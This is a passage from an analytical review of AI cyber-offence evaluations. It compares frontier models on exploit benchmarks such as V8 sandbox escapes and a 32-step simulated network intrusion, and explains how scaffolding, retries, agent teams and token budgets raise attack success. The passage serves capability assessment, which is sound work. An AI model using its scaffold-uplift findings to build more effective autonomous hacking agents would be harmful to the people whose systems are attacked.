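They argue that planning and memory problems are largely independent of the model, because no agent can judge how difficult a route will be. But their results suggest that better models help. The original PentestGPT took over five of the 13 machines with GPT-4o and eight with GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode. On GOAD, it took over none of the five computers with GPT-4o, one with GPT-5.2 and two with Claude Opus 4.5.

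A new version of PentestGPT, which keeps its findings in a separate database and estimates the difficulty of each route, gained control of 12 of the 13 machines. The machines come from public training sites, so newer models may have read solutions to them. Deng and colleagues excluded such solutions from the system's reference material but could not remove any from the models' training data. Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026) reports that the software now runs without a human and hands the work to Claude Code or Codex.

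A model's estimates of difficulty can be useful even when they are inaccurate. In a pilot study, GPT-4o's estimates of how many steps remained were off by 4.2 on average, a large error for attacks of five to ten steps. But it ranked routes from shorter to longer fairly well (correlation 0.71), and a ranking is enough to decide which route to drop.

A model can also escape a dead end by starting again. Glazunov and Brand hoped a model could consider several hypotheses in one attempt, but this was very inefficient, so they ran separate attempts instead. That is sensible when an attempt takes 16 steps, but when it takes hours, the model loses everything it has learned about the target unless the scaffold saves it. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested the value of keeping a record of what agents had learned by removing it from their system. The number of solved tasks fell only from 30 to 28, which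 could be chance, but the time to a successful exploit rose from about two hours to three and a half. Without the record, agents repeated earlier experiments and ran slow tools again.

An attempt can be long for reasons other than the difficulty of the exploit. Fang and colleagues recorded a successful attack in 2024 on a plugin for the website software WordPress that took 100 steps, 70 of them spent navigating the site. Several pages were too large for the agent's tools to return, so it had to pick out buttons and forms without reading the whole page. By contrast, GPT-4 needed an average of only 10.6 steps to exploit a serious flaw that let it break out of a container, which is meant to isolate a program from the rest of the computer.

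Navigation can determine whether an attempt succeeds. In that study, GPT-4 failed on the web application Iris because it could not navigate the menus and kept trying to use forms without opening them first. The flaw was rated only medium in severity, and the failure is weak evidence of whether GPT-4 could have exploited it.

In V8, most of the steps go into the exploit itself. Lee and Brumley write that in the runs where Claude Mythos Preview achieved code execution, it reached the patched code and built its first engine primitives within about 40 turns. It could read and write memory inside the sandbox by turn 60, and it got its own code to run between turns 110 and 200. These figures probably describe the faster runs, since Mythos Preview took 206 turns on average just to build a general primitive.

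Progress is also less steady than these milestones suggest. In one run on a WebAssembly flaw, Mythos Preview was credited with no capabilities until about turn 55, when it reached the patched code and demonstrated its first two engine primitives. It completed the rest of the exploit, including the sandbox escape, by turn 94. The grader scores only what a model submits, so some of the work must have been under way earlier, but the run would still have scored zero with a 50-turn limit.

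## How gradual gains in each step can look like a sudden ability

Comparisons between models can hide progress, just as a short turn limit can. If a task has many steps and failing any one of them fails the whole task, scores can stay near zero while models get steadily better at every step.

### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose an exploit takes n steps, a model completes each one with probability p, and the first failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the chance of completing the whole exploit is

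P = p^n

For an exploit with 20 steps, this gives:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole exploit |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12.2% |
| 95% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 81.8% |

A benchmark that records only complete exploits would show the success rate rising from almost nothing to more than 80%, while reliability at each step rose by 19 percentage points. Most of the gain comes when each step is already highly reliable. Raising reliability at each step from 80% to 81% adds 0.3 points to the overall success rate, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 15.

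A small benchmark makes the rise look even sharper. A model that succeeds at 80% of steps has about a 63% chance of solving none of 40 such tasks with one attempt at each.

Under this formula, a model still has to cut its failure rate per step by a factor of six or seven to get from 1% overall success to 50%, whether the exploit has 20 steps or 200. Models become able to complete longer exploits later, but their success rate rises no more steeply. An apparent jump could therefore mean that one release improved a great deal, or that nobody tested the models in between.

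### All-or-nothing scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), used the same reasoning to explain many of the jumps that researchers had reported in language models. They start from the observation that larger models predict text better in a smooth, regular way. If a model has N parameters, they write its chance of getting one token right as exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is positive and α negative. An answer with L tokens is correct only if every token is, so

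accuracy ≈ [exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" treats each token as a step. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all n tokens right with probability p^n. This assumes that tokens are independent, which the paper acknowledges is not true, but it says the approximation reproduces the reported curves well enough.

They then tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted only exact answers, performance on the longer answers jumped. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models got some answers exactly right.

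"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified there appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. When the paper replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score for Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score depends on how much probability a model gives the right answer. The paper also produced artificial "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

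Multiple-choice accuracy creates a jump without any multiplication. A model gets no credit until the right answer becomes its top choice, and then it gets full credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as putting a threshold on a smooth score. A turn limit can have the same effect on an exploit. Under ExploitBench's 300-turn limit, a model that needs 310 turns fails, but it would succeed if it needed 290.

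Berti and colleagues dispute the claim that the reported jumps "evaporate" under other metrics, and they question the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench. The emergence score divides the range of the results by the median change from one model size to the next. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is 85 points and the median change is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. That is below the cutoff, although most people would call the last step a jump.

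Other researchers have found abrupt changes under smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of exam questions at different points in training. Exam scores, and the smoother Brier score and probability given to the right answer, began to improve only when the models' prediction error fell below a certain level. This is evidence that improvement has a starting point, but the improvement after it could still be gradual.

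*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied small models that learned addition from different random starting points. The models' results formed two clusters, which remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's error on the worst token in each answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of accuracy scores but reports discontinuous changes in continuous measurements taken inside the network. These experiments make it plausible that some abilities really do appear abruptly, although none of them involved exploitation.

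An attacker also needs complete success. Somebody who has finished 19 of 20 steps usually doesn't yet control the machine, and a smoother metric would not change that. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly found that, in a word-unscrambling task, counting wrong tokens barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and was a poor guide to how many words a model got right. The paper also tried another smooth measure and concluded that even a precise forecast of it would be too noisy to convert into a forecast of correct answers.

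Schaeffer and colleagues may therefore be right that a model's underlying abilities improve gradually, even if the number of successful attacks rises quickly. If so, researchers may be able to forecast that rise, but they would first need to find a measure of partial progress that predicts complete exploits.

### Skills that have to work together

An exploit may also need several skills at the same time, such as understanding a compiler and writing precise code.

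*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this in small diffusion models, which generate images. The training images showed circles and triangles of various colours and sizes, but only in some combinations, such as large red triangles and large blue circles. The researchers then asked the models for combinations they had never seen. Control over each property improved during training, but the ability to combine them appeared suddenly, because an image is correct only if every property is.

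The researchers calculated accuracy by multiplying the probabilities for shape, colour and size, so some of the suddenness comes from their metric. But the multiplication also reflects the task, since a blue circle is wrong if the request was for a blue triangle. The researchers warn against applying their results directly to large models.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) proves, under two assumptions, that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. This seems at first to contradict the idea that gradual gains in each step can look like a sudden ability. The proof assumes that understanding a piece of text requires a random handful of skills from a long list, and that a model's avoidable prediction errors fall by roughly half for every tenfold increase in parameters and data. Arora and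 Goyal think "slow emergence" is a better name for what happens on most tasks.

The two results are compatible. A model that fails at 4% of uses of a skill fails at about 8% of tasks that need two such skills. If its failure rate per skill halves, it fails at about 4% of those tasks, the same rate it previously had on single skills. On Arora and Goyal's figures, a model would therefore need about ten times the scale to reach the same success rate on tasks that need twice as many skills, but its success rate would not rise more steeply.

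Their theory also helps answer whether a model is only recalling its training data. Ten thousand skills can form more than 400 trillion combinations of four, far too many for a training corpus to cover. A model that can handle even a tenth of them must have learned to combine skills in ways it never saw in training. By the same reasoning, a model could write a kind of exploit that nobody had published. But the theory is about answering questions on a piece of text, and an exploit can require a hundred correct actions as well as the right understanding.

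### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time instead of steps. The research organisation METR had tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, security, reasoning and machine learning, and estimated how long each would take a human. Ord found that the results roughly fit a constant risk of failure for every minute of human work. Each agent then has a half-life T, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and its success rate on a task of length t is

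P = 2^(−t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took this as a sign that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

METR found that T, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, doubled about every seven months. At that pace, an agent's success rate on a fixed task would take about 19 months to rise from 1% to 50%, which is fast but leaves time to notice the improvement.

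The constant rate did not hold up well. It implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that they are four to six times shorter. In February 2026, as Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, an analysis by Gus Hamilton changed Ord's mind. Hamilton fitted the curve

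P = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

where λ sets the overall time scale and k determines how the risk changes. If k is 1, the risk is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

But Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a falling average doesn't show that the risk falls within any single task. Suppose half of the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%. The average risk at the start is 5.5%. After 30 minutes, the agent has failed at 96% of the harder tasks but only 26% of the easier ones, so the average risk in the remaining attempts is about 1.5%, even though the risk in each task never changed. METR's curves alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

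Zhao therefore tested the same steps at two task lengths. Qwen3-8B had to carry out a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48. The implied failure rate per step rose from about 0.6% to 1.4%, although the calculations were identical. In a follow-up, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and asking for more steps made little difference. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop when the chain grew from 48 steps to 96.

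Multiplying success rates from short security tests may overestimate an agent's chance of completing a long attack. Late in an exploit, the agent has to work with a long history of commands and output, and may be less reliable than it was on the same step in isolation.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, identify another reason why later steps go wrong. They begin by solving p^n for the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s:

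H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. The gain of less than one percentage point would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer.

The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which word to look up next, and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the history, models made more errors of their own, including the larger models.

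In models that reason before answering, early errors did not make later ones more likely. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single reply, while GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100. Unlike a slow rise in p, the success rate per step, a new training method that stops early errors from causing later ones could make many long tasks feasible at once.

### A 32-step attack

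The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a test called The Last Ones, which records both partial progress and complete success. It simulates a company network with about 20 machines. An agent that already has access to the network must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. These include exploiting flaws, stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the steps form nine milestones, so researchers can give partial credit.

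According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts, making it the first model to finish.

The formula makes a testable prediction here. If every step has the same success rate and the first failure ends the attempt, the average number of completed steps is p + p² + … + p³². Choosing p to match each model's average also fixes how often it should finish:

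| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| Success per step that gives this average | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| Predicted complete attacks | 22% | 46% |
| Actual complete attacks | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The formula correctly predicts that a modest gain in average progress can accompany a large gain in complete attacks. It predicts more complete attacks than either model achieved, but ten attempts per model are too few to rule out bad luck. With a true success rate of 22%, Opus 4.6 would have a 9% chance of completing none of its ten attempts. Even the difference between Opus 4.6's zero complete attacks and Mythos Preview's three is weak evidence by itself that Mythos Preview is better. If the models were equally good and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, there would be about a 10% chance that all three were Mythos Preview's.

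The later part of the attack is probably harder than the beginning, because both models' failed attempts got further than they would have if every step were equally difficult, and both models finished less often. Mythos Preview's three complete attacks account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failures averaged about 18 steps. With equally difficult steps, they should have averaged about 13. Opus 4.6's failures averaged 16, compared with a prediction of 12.

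The models can also keep trying after a failure, until they have used 100 million tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so some of the failures may be attempts that ran out of tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six times in ten. The newer version also completed three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version had never finished.

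### Single exploits and whole operations

Irregular tests models both on short, separate tasks and on long operations. Its results for GPT-6 Astra are a harder test of the formula:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
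| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Sol's results fit a scenario with eight steps, since 0.85^8 is about 27%. Astra's results do not fit any number of steps, because a model that always succeeds at each step should always complete the whole scenario, and Astra completed it 59% of the time. Its failures must come from something that the separate exploitation tasks do not measure.

Avoiding detection may be part of it, but that score hardly changed, so it can't explain why success on scenarios doubled. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the scenarios, suggests another explanation. The company bases them on real incidents and includes simulated employees, defensive software and choices between several routes. It says models that do well on single tasks often fail to put them in the right order or to fix problems they caused themselves. Astra may have improved at this coordination.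 It solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so most of its failures were on scenarios it could sometimes complete.

The scores are also very noisy. In an earlier report, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol scored 91% on finding and exploiting flaws and 28% on a set of 11 scenarios. Using those figures, the estimated length of a scenario is between 13 and 14 steps instead of 8. The 100% score is no more reliable, because there are only 22 separate tasks in the whole set.

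On FrontierCyber, where models attack real products with no planted flaws, Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. Sol's success rates were almost the same on the easy, medium and hard ones, at 14%, 15% and 17%, while Astra's were 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. A general rise in reliability alone should have kept Astra's rates similar across the easy, medium and hard challenges, so the challenges clearly differ in more than the number of steps.

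### Retries, mixtures and hard steps

Agents can often retry a failed step. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each step, notices every failure and gets one independent retry, its chance per step rises to 96%, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 1% to 44%. A second retry at each step raises the chance of completing all 20 to 85%. If the agent notices only half of its failures, one retry raises that chance from 1% to 8%. A model could therefore complete many more long tasks by getting better at recognising failure, without getting better at any step on the first try. METR's researchers read failed attempts by GPT-4 and a newer model and found that the newer one adapted much better to its mistakes.

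Using the average success rate per step can also give a wrong prediction when some targets are much easier than others. Suppose a model succeeds at 99% of the steps on half of its targets and 61% on the other half. Its average is 80%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 1% of 20-step exploits. But it completes 82% of those on the easier targets and almost none of the others, or 41% overall. Steps on one target can also share a cause of failure, such as a misunderstanding of the flaw at the start, which leaves one chance to fail instead of twenty.

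One hard step can matter more than all the others together, as the sandbox did for most models on V8. When steps differ in difficulty, the formula becomes P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. If a model is 99% reliable at 19 steps but has only a 5% chance at the twentieth, it completes 4% of attempts. Perfecting the 19 easier steps would raise this only to 5%, while raising the hard one to 50% would raise it to 41%. The success rate then depends mainly on the model's ability at that one step, and little on compounding. If the model learns the step suddenly, perhaps by finding a trick that works on many targets, its overall score will jump too.

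Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a system for rating the difficulty of an attack, allows for such differences. Apart from a small correction and an allowance for planning, it combines the scores of the steps as

ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ)

Two steps that both score 3.0 give a total of 3.7, while a step of 3.0 and one of 1.9 give 3.2, so the hardest step largely determines the total. Combining scores this way has the same structure as multiplying the steps' probabilities of success, if each score is the logarithm of −ln(p), where p is the probability of completing that step. In Irregular's example, a ten-step attack based on the Russian hacking group APT29, the hardest step scores 3.4 and one of the easiest 0.8. On this reading, −ln(p) is about 13 times as large for the harder step. But Irregular rates difficulty for humans, and the FrontierCyber results suggest that models may find different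 things hard.

An average doesn't show whether a model is stuck on one hard step or gradually doing worse as the attack goes on. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or could not sustain a long attack. Starting the model at step 12, with everything it needed from the earlier steps, would help to separate the two explanations, because if it still stalled there, the length of the attack could not be the reason.

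## What better scaffolding and larger budgets add

A model that scores zero on a test may still have the skill being tested. One way to check is to retest the same model with better scaffolding or a larger budget. If the score rises, the model could do more than the first test showed. If it stays at zero, the model more likely lacks the skill, though a different kind of help might still have worked.

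### Prompts, plans and turn limits

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used a few weeks of ordinary improvements to raise language models' score on InterCode-CTF to 81 of 85 (95%). The test has 100 capture-the-flag challenges from a practice site for high-school students, but the paper excluded 15 that no longer worked or required internet access or images. Earlier scores had suggested that language models were poor hackers. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 challenges in the original test, and Google's Gemini 1.0 later solved 24 of 81.

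The original scaffold allowed ten turns, showed the model only its last five actions and cut every output to 500 characters. Agents often found the flag but had no turns left to submit it. The researchers gave the agent its full history, allowed longer outputs, installed programs it had tried to use and had it write down its reasoning before each action. The final version allowed 30 turns and used a stronger OpenAI model, o1-preview, to write a plan partway through.

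With the original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 challenges in ten attempts at each. With the final scaffold, it solved 79 in five attempts at each, even when it did its own planning. The original result therefore understated the number of challenges the model could solve by almost half.

The agent solved only three fewer challenges without the planning step, and four fewer when it went back to ten turns. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini reduced the total by ten, more than any single change to the scaffold. The remaining improvements apparently made up for whichever one was removed, so the experiment does not show which mattered most.

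The 95% may also overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose their improvements by reading logs from the same challenges they scored it on, so some of the changes may not help on others. Some of the answers may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven of those were probably easy to guess. But both scaffolds used the same GPT-4o model, so contamination alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 43 to 79.

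A year later, a stronger model needed very little of this help. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (*GPT-5 at CTFs*, 2025) entered GPT-5 in three live competitions with newly written challenges. They pasted each challenge into ChatGPT with a prompt a few sentences long, or used Codex. GPT-5 beat at least 90% of the teams in each competition and came 25th of 368 in the hardest. When one of its solutions failed, it needed only the error message to fix the problem. These rankings sound more impressive than the ten challenges it solved across all three events, because most teams evidently solved very few.

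### Retries

The simplest way to help a model is to give it more attempts. In the original InterCode-CTF scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 challenges with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. If every challenge had been equally hard, the simple pass@k formula predicts that it would have solved 83 with ten. GPT-4o must have had almost no chance of solving many of the challenges in that scaffold, even with repeated attempts. The better scaffold solved at least 36 of the 42 challenges that remained unsolved after ten attempts.

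Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much an attacker could improve an agent for less than $36, the price of eight hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 36 of the InterCode-CTF challenges. With one 20-turn attempt at each, the model solved 58%. The best use of the budget raised this by more than 40%, to at least 81%.

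The most effective method was to have the model read its failed attempt and rewrite the description of the task before trying again. This took only one extra reply per attempt and worked better than plain retries. Allowing more turns also helped, but the agent often got stuck repeating the same command. The model could also design better workflows for itself, although the results varied a lot. (The researchers tried further training as well, but that changes the model.)

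Retries bring diminishing returns. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues describe them with a curve that can be written as

pass@k ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b))

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the model and the test. With a = 0.545 and b = 0.5, for example, one attempt succeeds on 58% of tasks, ten attempts on 84% and a hundred on 95%. The first nine retries add 26 percentage points, and the next 90 add about 11.

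The 40% improvement is the gain from making several attempts instead of one, so it applies only to an attacker who can start again. Someone analysing a program on their own computer can do so, but a live website may lock the account after a few failed logins. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues therefore recommend separate assessments for the two situations.

### Teams of agents

A team of agents can divide the work so that no single agent has to keep the whole attack in its context window. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) describes such a team, built from copies of GPT-4. A planner explored a website and decided what to attack. A manager then chose among six agents, most of which specialized in one kind of web flaw and had instructions and documents about it. The manager also read what earlier agents had found and could send another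 agent with better instructions.

The researchers tested the team on 14 web vulnerabilities without telling it what the flaws were. With five attempts at each, the team exploited 42% of them, and a single GPT-4 agent exploited half as many. About 13 of the team's 70 attempts succeeded (18%), compared with about three of the single agent's.

One attempt by the team could involve many attempts by its members, though. On one website, the manager sent the same specialist three times. The first run stopped early, the second exploited a different flaw, and the third exploited the intended one. The manager then sent a database specialist three times, without success, and called a third kind of specialist. The single agent exploited about 21% of the flaws in five runs, close to the team's 18% in one attempt. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from extra tries. To check, the researchers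 would have had to give the single agent as many runs as the whole team used.

Extra tries probably don't fully explain the agent team's results. When the researchers replaced the specialists with general agents, the team exploited half as many flaws. When they chose specialists at random instead of using the planner and manager, it exploited only one flaw, in a single attempt. The planner seems to have been particularly valuable in deciding where to look, although these counts are very small.

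The team scaffold did not help weaker models. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B exploited no vulnerabilities with it. Llama refused 31% of the time, and the open models often repeated the same wrong approach.

*AutoPentest* (2025) questions the term "zero-day" in the title, because these flaws already had CVE entries. But the researchers made sure the agents could not look the flaws up, and all 14 became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the experiment is a reasonable test of finding and exploiting a flaw without a description. *AutoPentest* also quotes an earlier result from the same project, 53% of 15 flaws. That is only two more flaws than 42% of 14, so a small change in the list of tasks can noticeably change the score.

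### Coaching and Codex on V8

ExploitBench offers the best comparison between the effect of scaffolding and the difference between models, because Lee and Brumley ran the same V8 tasks in several ways. In the coached version, the scaffold prompted a model to submit what it had if it had not submitted anything for 50 turns, and to continue if it stopped early. Once the model had used three-quarters of its turns, the scaffold also prompted it to concentrate on the highest capability still within reach.

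The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage, without and with coaching. Models had three attempts at each flaw in each version.

| Model | Triggered | Engine primitives | General primitives | Code execution | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 → 38 | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | 18 → 16 | $204 → $299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 → 32 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 | $51 → $67 |
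| Opus 4.7 | 24 → 27 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | $30 → $46 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21 → 21 | 10 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $35 → $53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 → 11 | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $28 → $20 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 → 16 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $6 → $7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 → 21 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $5 → $7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 5 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $1 → $3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $1 → $2 |

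GPT-5.5 benefited most, mainly in building engine primitives. Some of this gain may come from the model submitting results it would otherwise have left unsubmitted, because the grader credits only what a model submits and one of the messages asks for a submission. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, partly because of failed connections.

Mythos Preview's drop from 18 code executions to 16 could easily be luck. If a model has a one-in-three chance of exploiting a flaw in each attempt, it will fail all three attempts about 30% of the time. With coaching, Mythos Preview also escaped the sandbox on more flaws. The message about focusing on a reachable goal may have led it to stop at general primitives, but Lee and Brumley did not test the messages separately.

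They also tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own command-line tool, which manages the model's context and has its own prompts:

| GPT-5.5 with | Triggered | Engine primitives | General primitives | Code execution | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Coaching | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |

Codex and coaching each raised the number of flaws with engine primitives by a similar amount, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. Results from the plain scaffold therefore understated what GPT-5.5 could do at that stage.

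The single code execution came at turn 165 on a WebAssembly flaw and cost $17.80. In the plain scaffold, one GPT-5.5 attempt on the same flaw had already demonstrated every capability except code execution. (Anthropic's account of ExploitBench gives GPT-5.5's total as two flaws, not one.) Mythos Preview exploited the WebAssembly flaw in all three of its plain attempts.

Even this success leaves a large gap between the models. In roughly 370 attempts across the three settings, GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw to run its own code. Mythos Preview did so with 18 flaws in about 120 attempts, without coaching or special software, though it cost about four times as much per attempt as GPT-5.5 in the plain scaffold.

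### Larger token budgets

With more tokens, an agent can test more ideas and recover from more mistakes. AISI's researchers measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 made five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Five of the models also attempted The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens.

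No current model can keep that much text in its context window, so the scaffold replaced earlier parts of the attempt with a summary whenever the text grew too long. It also showed the model whether each submission was correct, which prevented the model from stopping after mistaking a failed submission for a success.

All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million tokens. The paper measures the remaining growth as

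g = [score at the limit − score at half the limit] / log₁₀ 2

and counts a model as still improving if g is at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. That is a low bar. With 71 challenges and five attempts at each, a model passes it if only two attempts succeed for the first time between 25 and 50 million tokens. The result shows that 50 million tokens did not reveal everything the models could do, but the unseen part may be small.

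On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had stopped improving, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one. This Mythos Preview was a newer version than the one in AISI's first report, which was still making progress at the same limit. A flat curve can therefore mean either that the model is stuck or that it has little left to do, and readers need the average score to tell which.

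Newer models gained more from large budgets. They solved harder capture-the-flag challenges, did so more consistently, and used fewer tokens on the challenges they could solve. A test with a small budget can therefore underestimate newer models more than older ones.

How an agent uses its tokens matters as well as how many it has. For tests outside security, the paper compares one long attempt with ten shorter ones that share the same total budget. On Terminal-Bench, whose command-line tasks are probably the most similar to exploitation, ten attempts solved 72.0% and one attempt solved 65.7%. Splitting helped only when the total budget was at least five million tokens, because with less, the shorter attempts ended before making much progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with a single long attempt.

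### Can weaker models catch up?

In 2026, several groups argued that a good scaffold can make weaker or openly available models much more dangerous. The most detailed evidence comes from a multi-agent system that Wang, Guo and colleagues built from the open GLM models. A planner proposes up to three ways to exploit a flaw, and three agents test them in parallel. A controller accepts progress only if the test results confirm it, and all the agents share a record of what has worked and failed. The agents also receive advice written by human experts for each stage of the work.

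The team's agents run on OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, so the researchers also tested OpenCode alone and the simpler ReAct scaffold, both with GLM-5.2. Every system had up to eight hours per task. The numbers are tasks solved out of 40.

| Test | ReAct | OpenCode | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 33 | 35 | 39 |
| CVE-Bench, with information about the flaw | 34 | 35 | 40 |
| CVE-Bench, without it | 20 | 26 | 39 |

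Using a team of agents helped most when the agents had to find the flaw themselves, which fits the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose agent team depended heavily on its planner. When the agents already knew about the flaw, the simpler scaffolds did nearly as well.

Results on ExploitGym, which is much harder, are less clear. GLM-5.2 solved 39 of the 869 tasks in Claude Code and 79 in the team. GLM-5.3 solved 130 in Claude Code and 157 in the team. However, the team attempted only 225 tasks with GLM-5.2 and 485 with GLM-5.3, and the researchers' own security experts chose them. The percentages are not comparable, because the experts may have picked easier tasks. The counts are more useful, because attempting the remaining tasks could not have lowered the team's count.

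Even by this cautious measure, the team with GLM-5.3 solved more tasks than GPT-5.5 in Codex, which solved 129, but far fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which solved 293. If the team had kept its success rate on all 869 tasks, it would have solved about 281, but that assumes the experts' selection was typical. The team cost $21 per task, compared with about $147 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the 40-task experiment that also tested the expert advice and the shared record, the team's total fell from 30 to 18 when the agents had to test one route at a time. Carrying out the whole attack in one go instead of in stages reduced the total from 30 to 24. Testing several routes at once is a form of retrying, so part of the team's advantage again comes from more attempts within the same time. Testing one route at a time also raised the cost per task from $8.61 to $13.95, because the agents spent longer on routes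 that failed.

The team's V8 results are consistent with scaffolding helping models get as far as the sandbox, but they don't show that it can help a weaker model escape. With GLM-5.3, the team exploited 44 of the 72 V8 flaws it attempted on ExploitGym, while the older GLM 5.1 never escaped V8's sandbox on ExploitBench. But Lee and Brumley point out that ExploitGym switches off defences by default, which makes success there roughly equivalent to building engine primitives on ExploitBench. Coaching and Codex also raised GPT-5.5's score at that stage.

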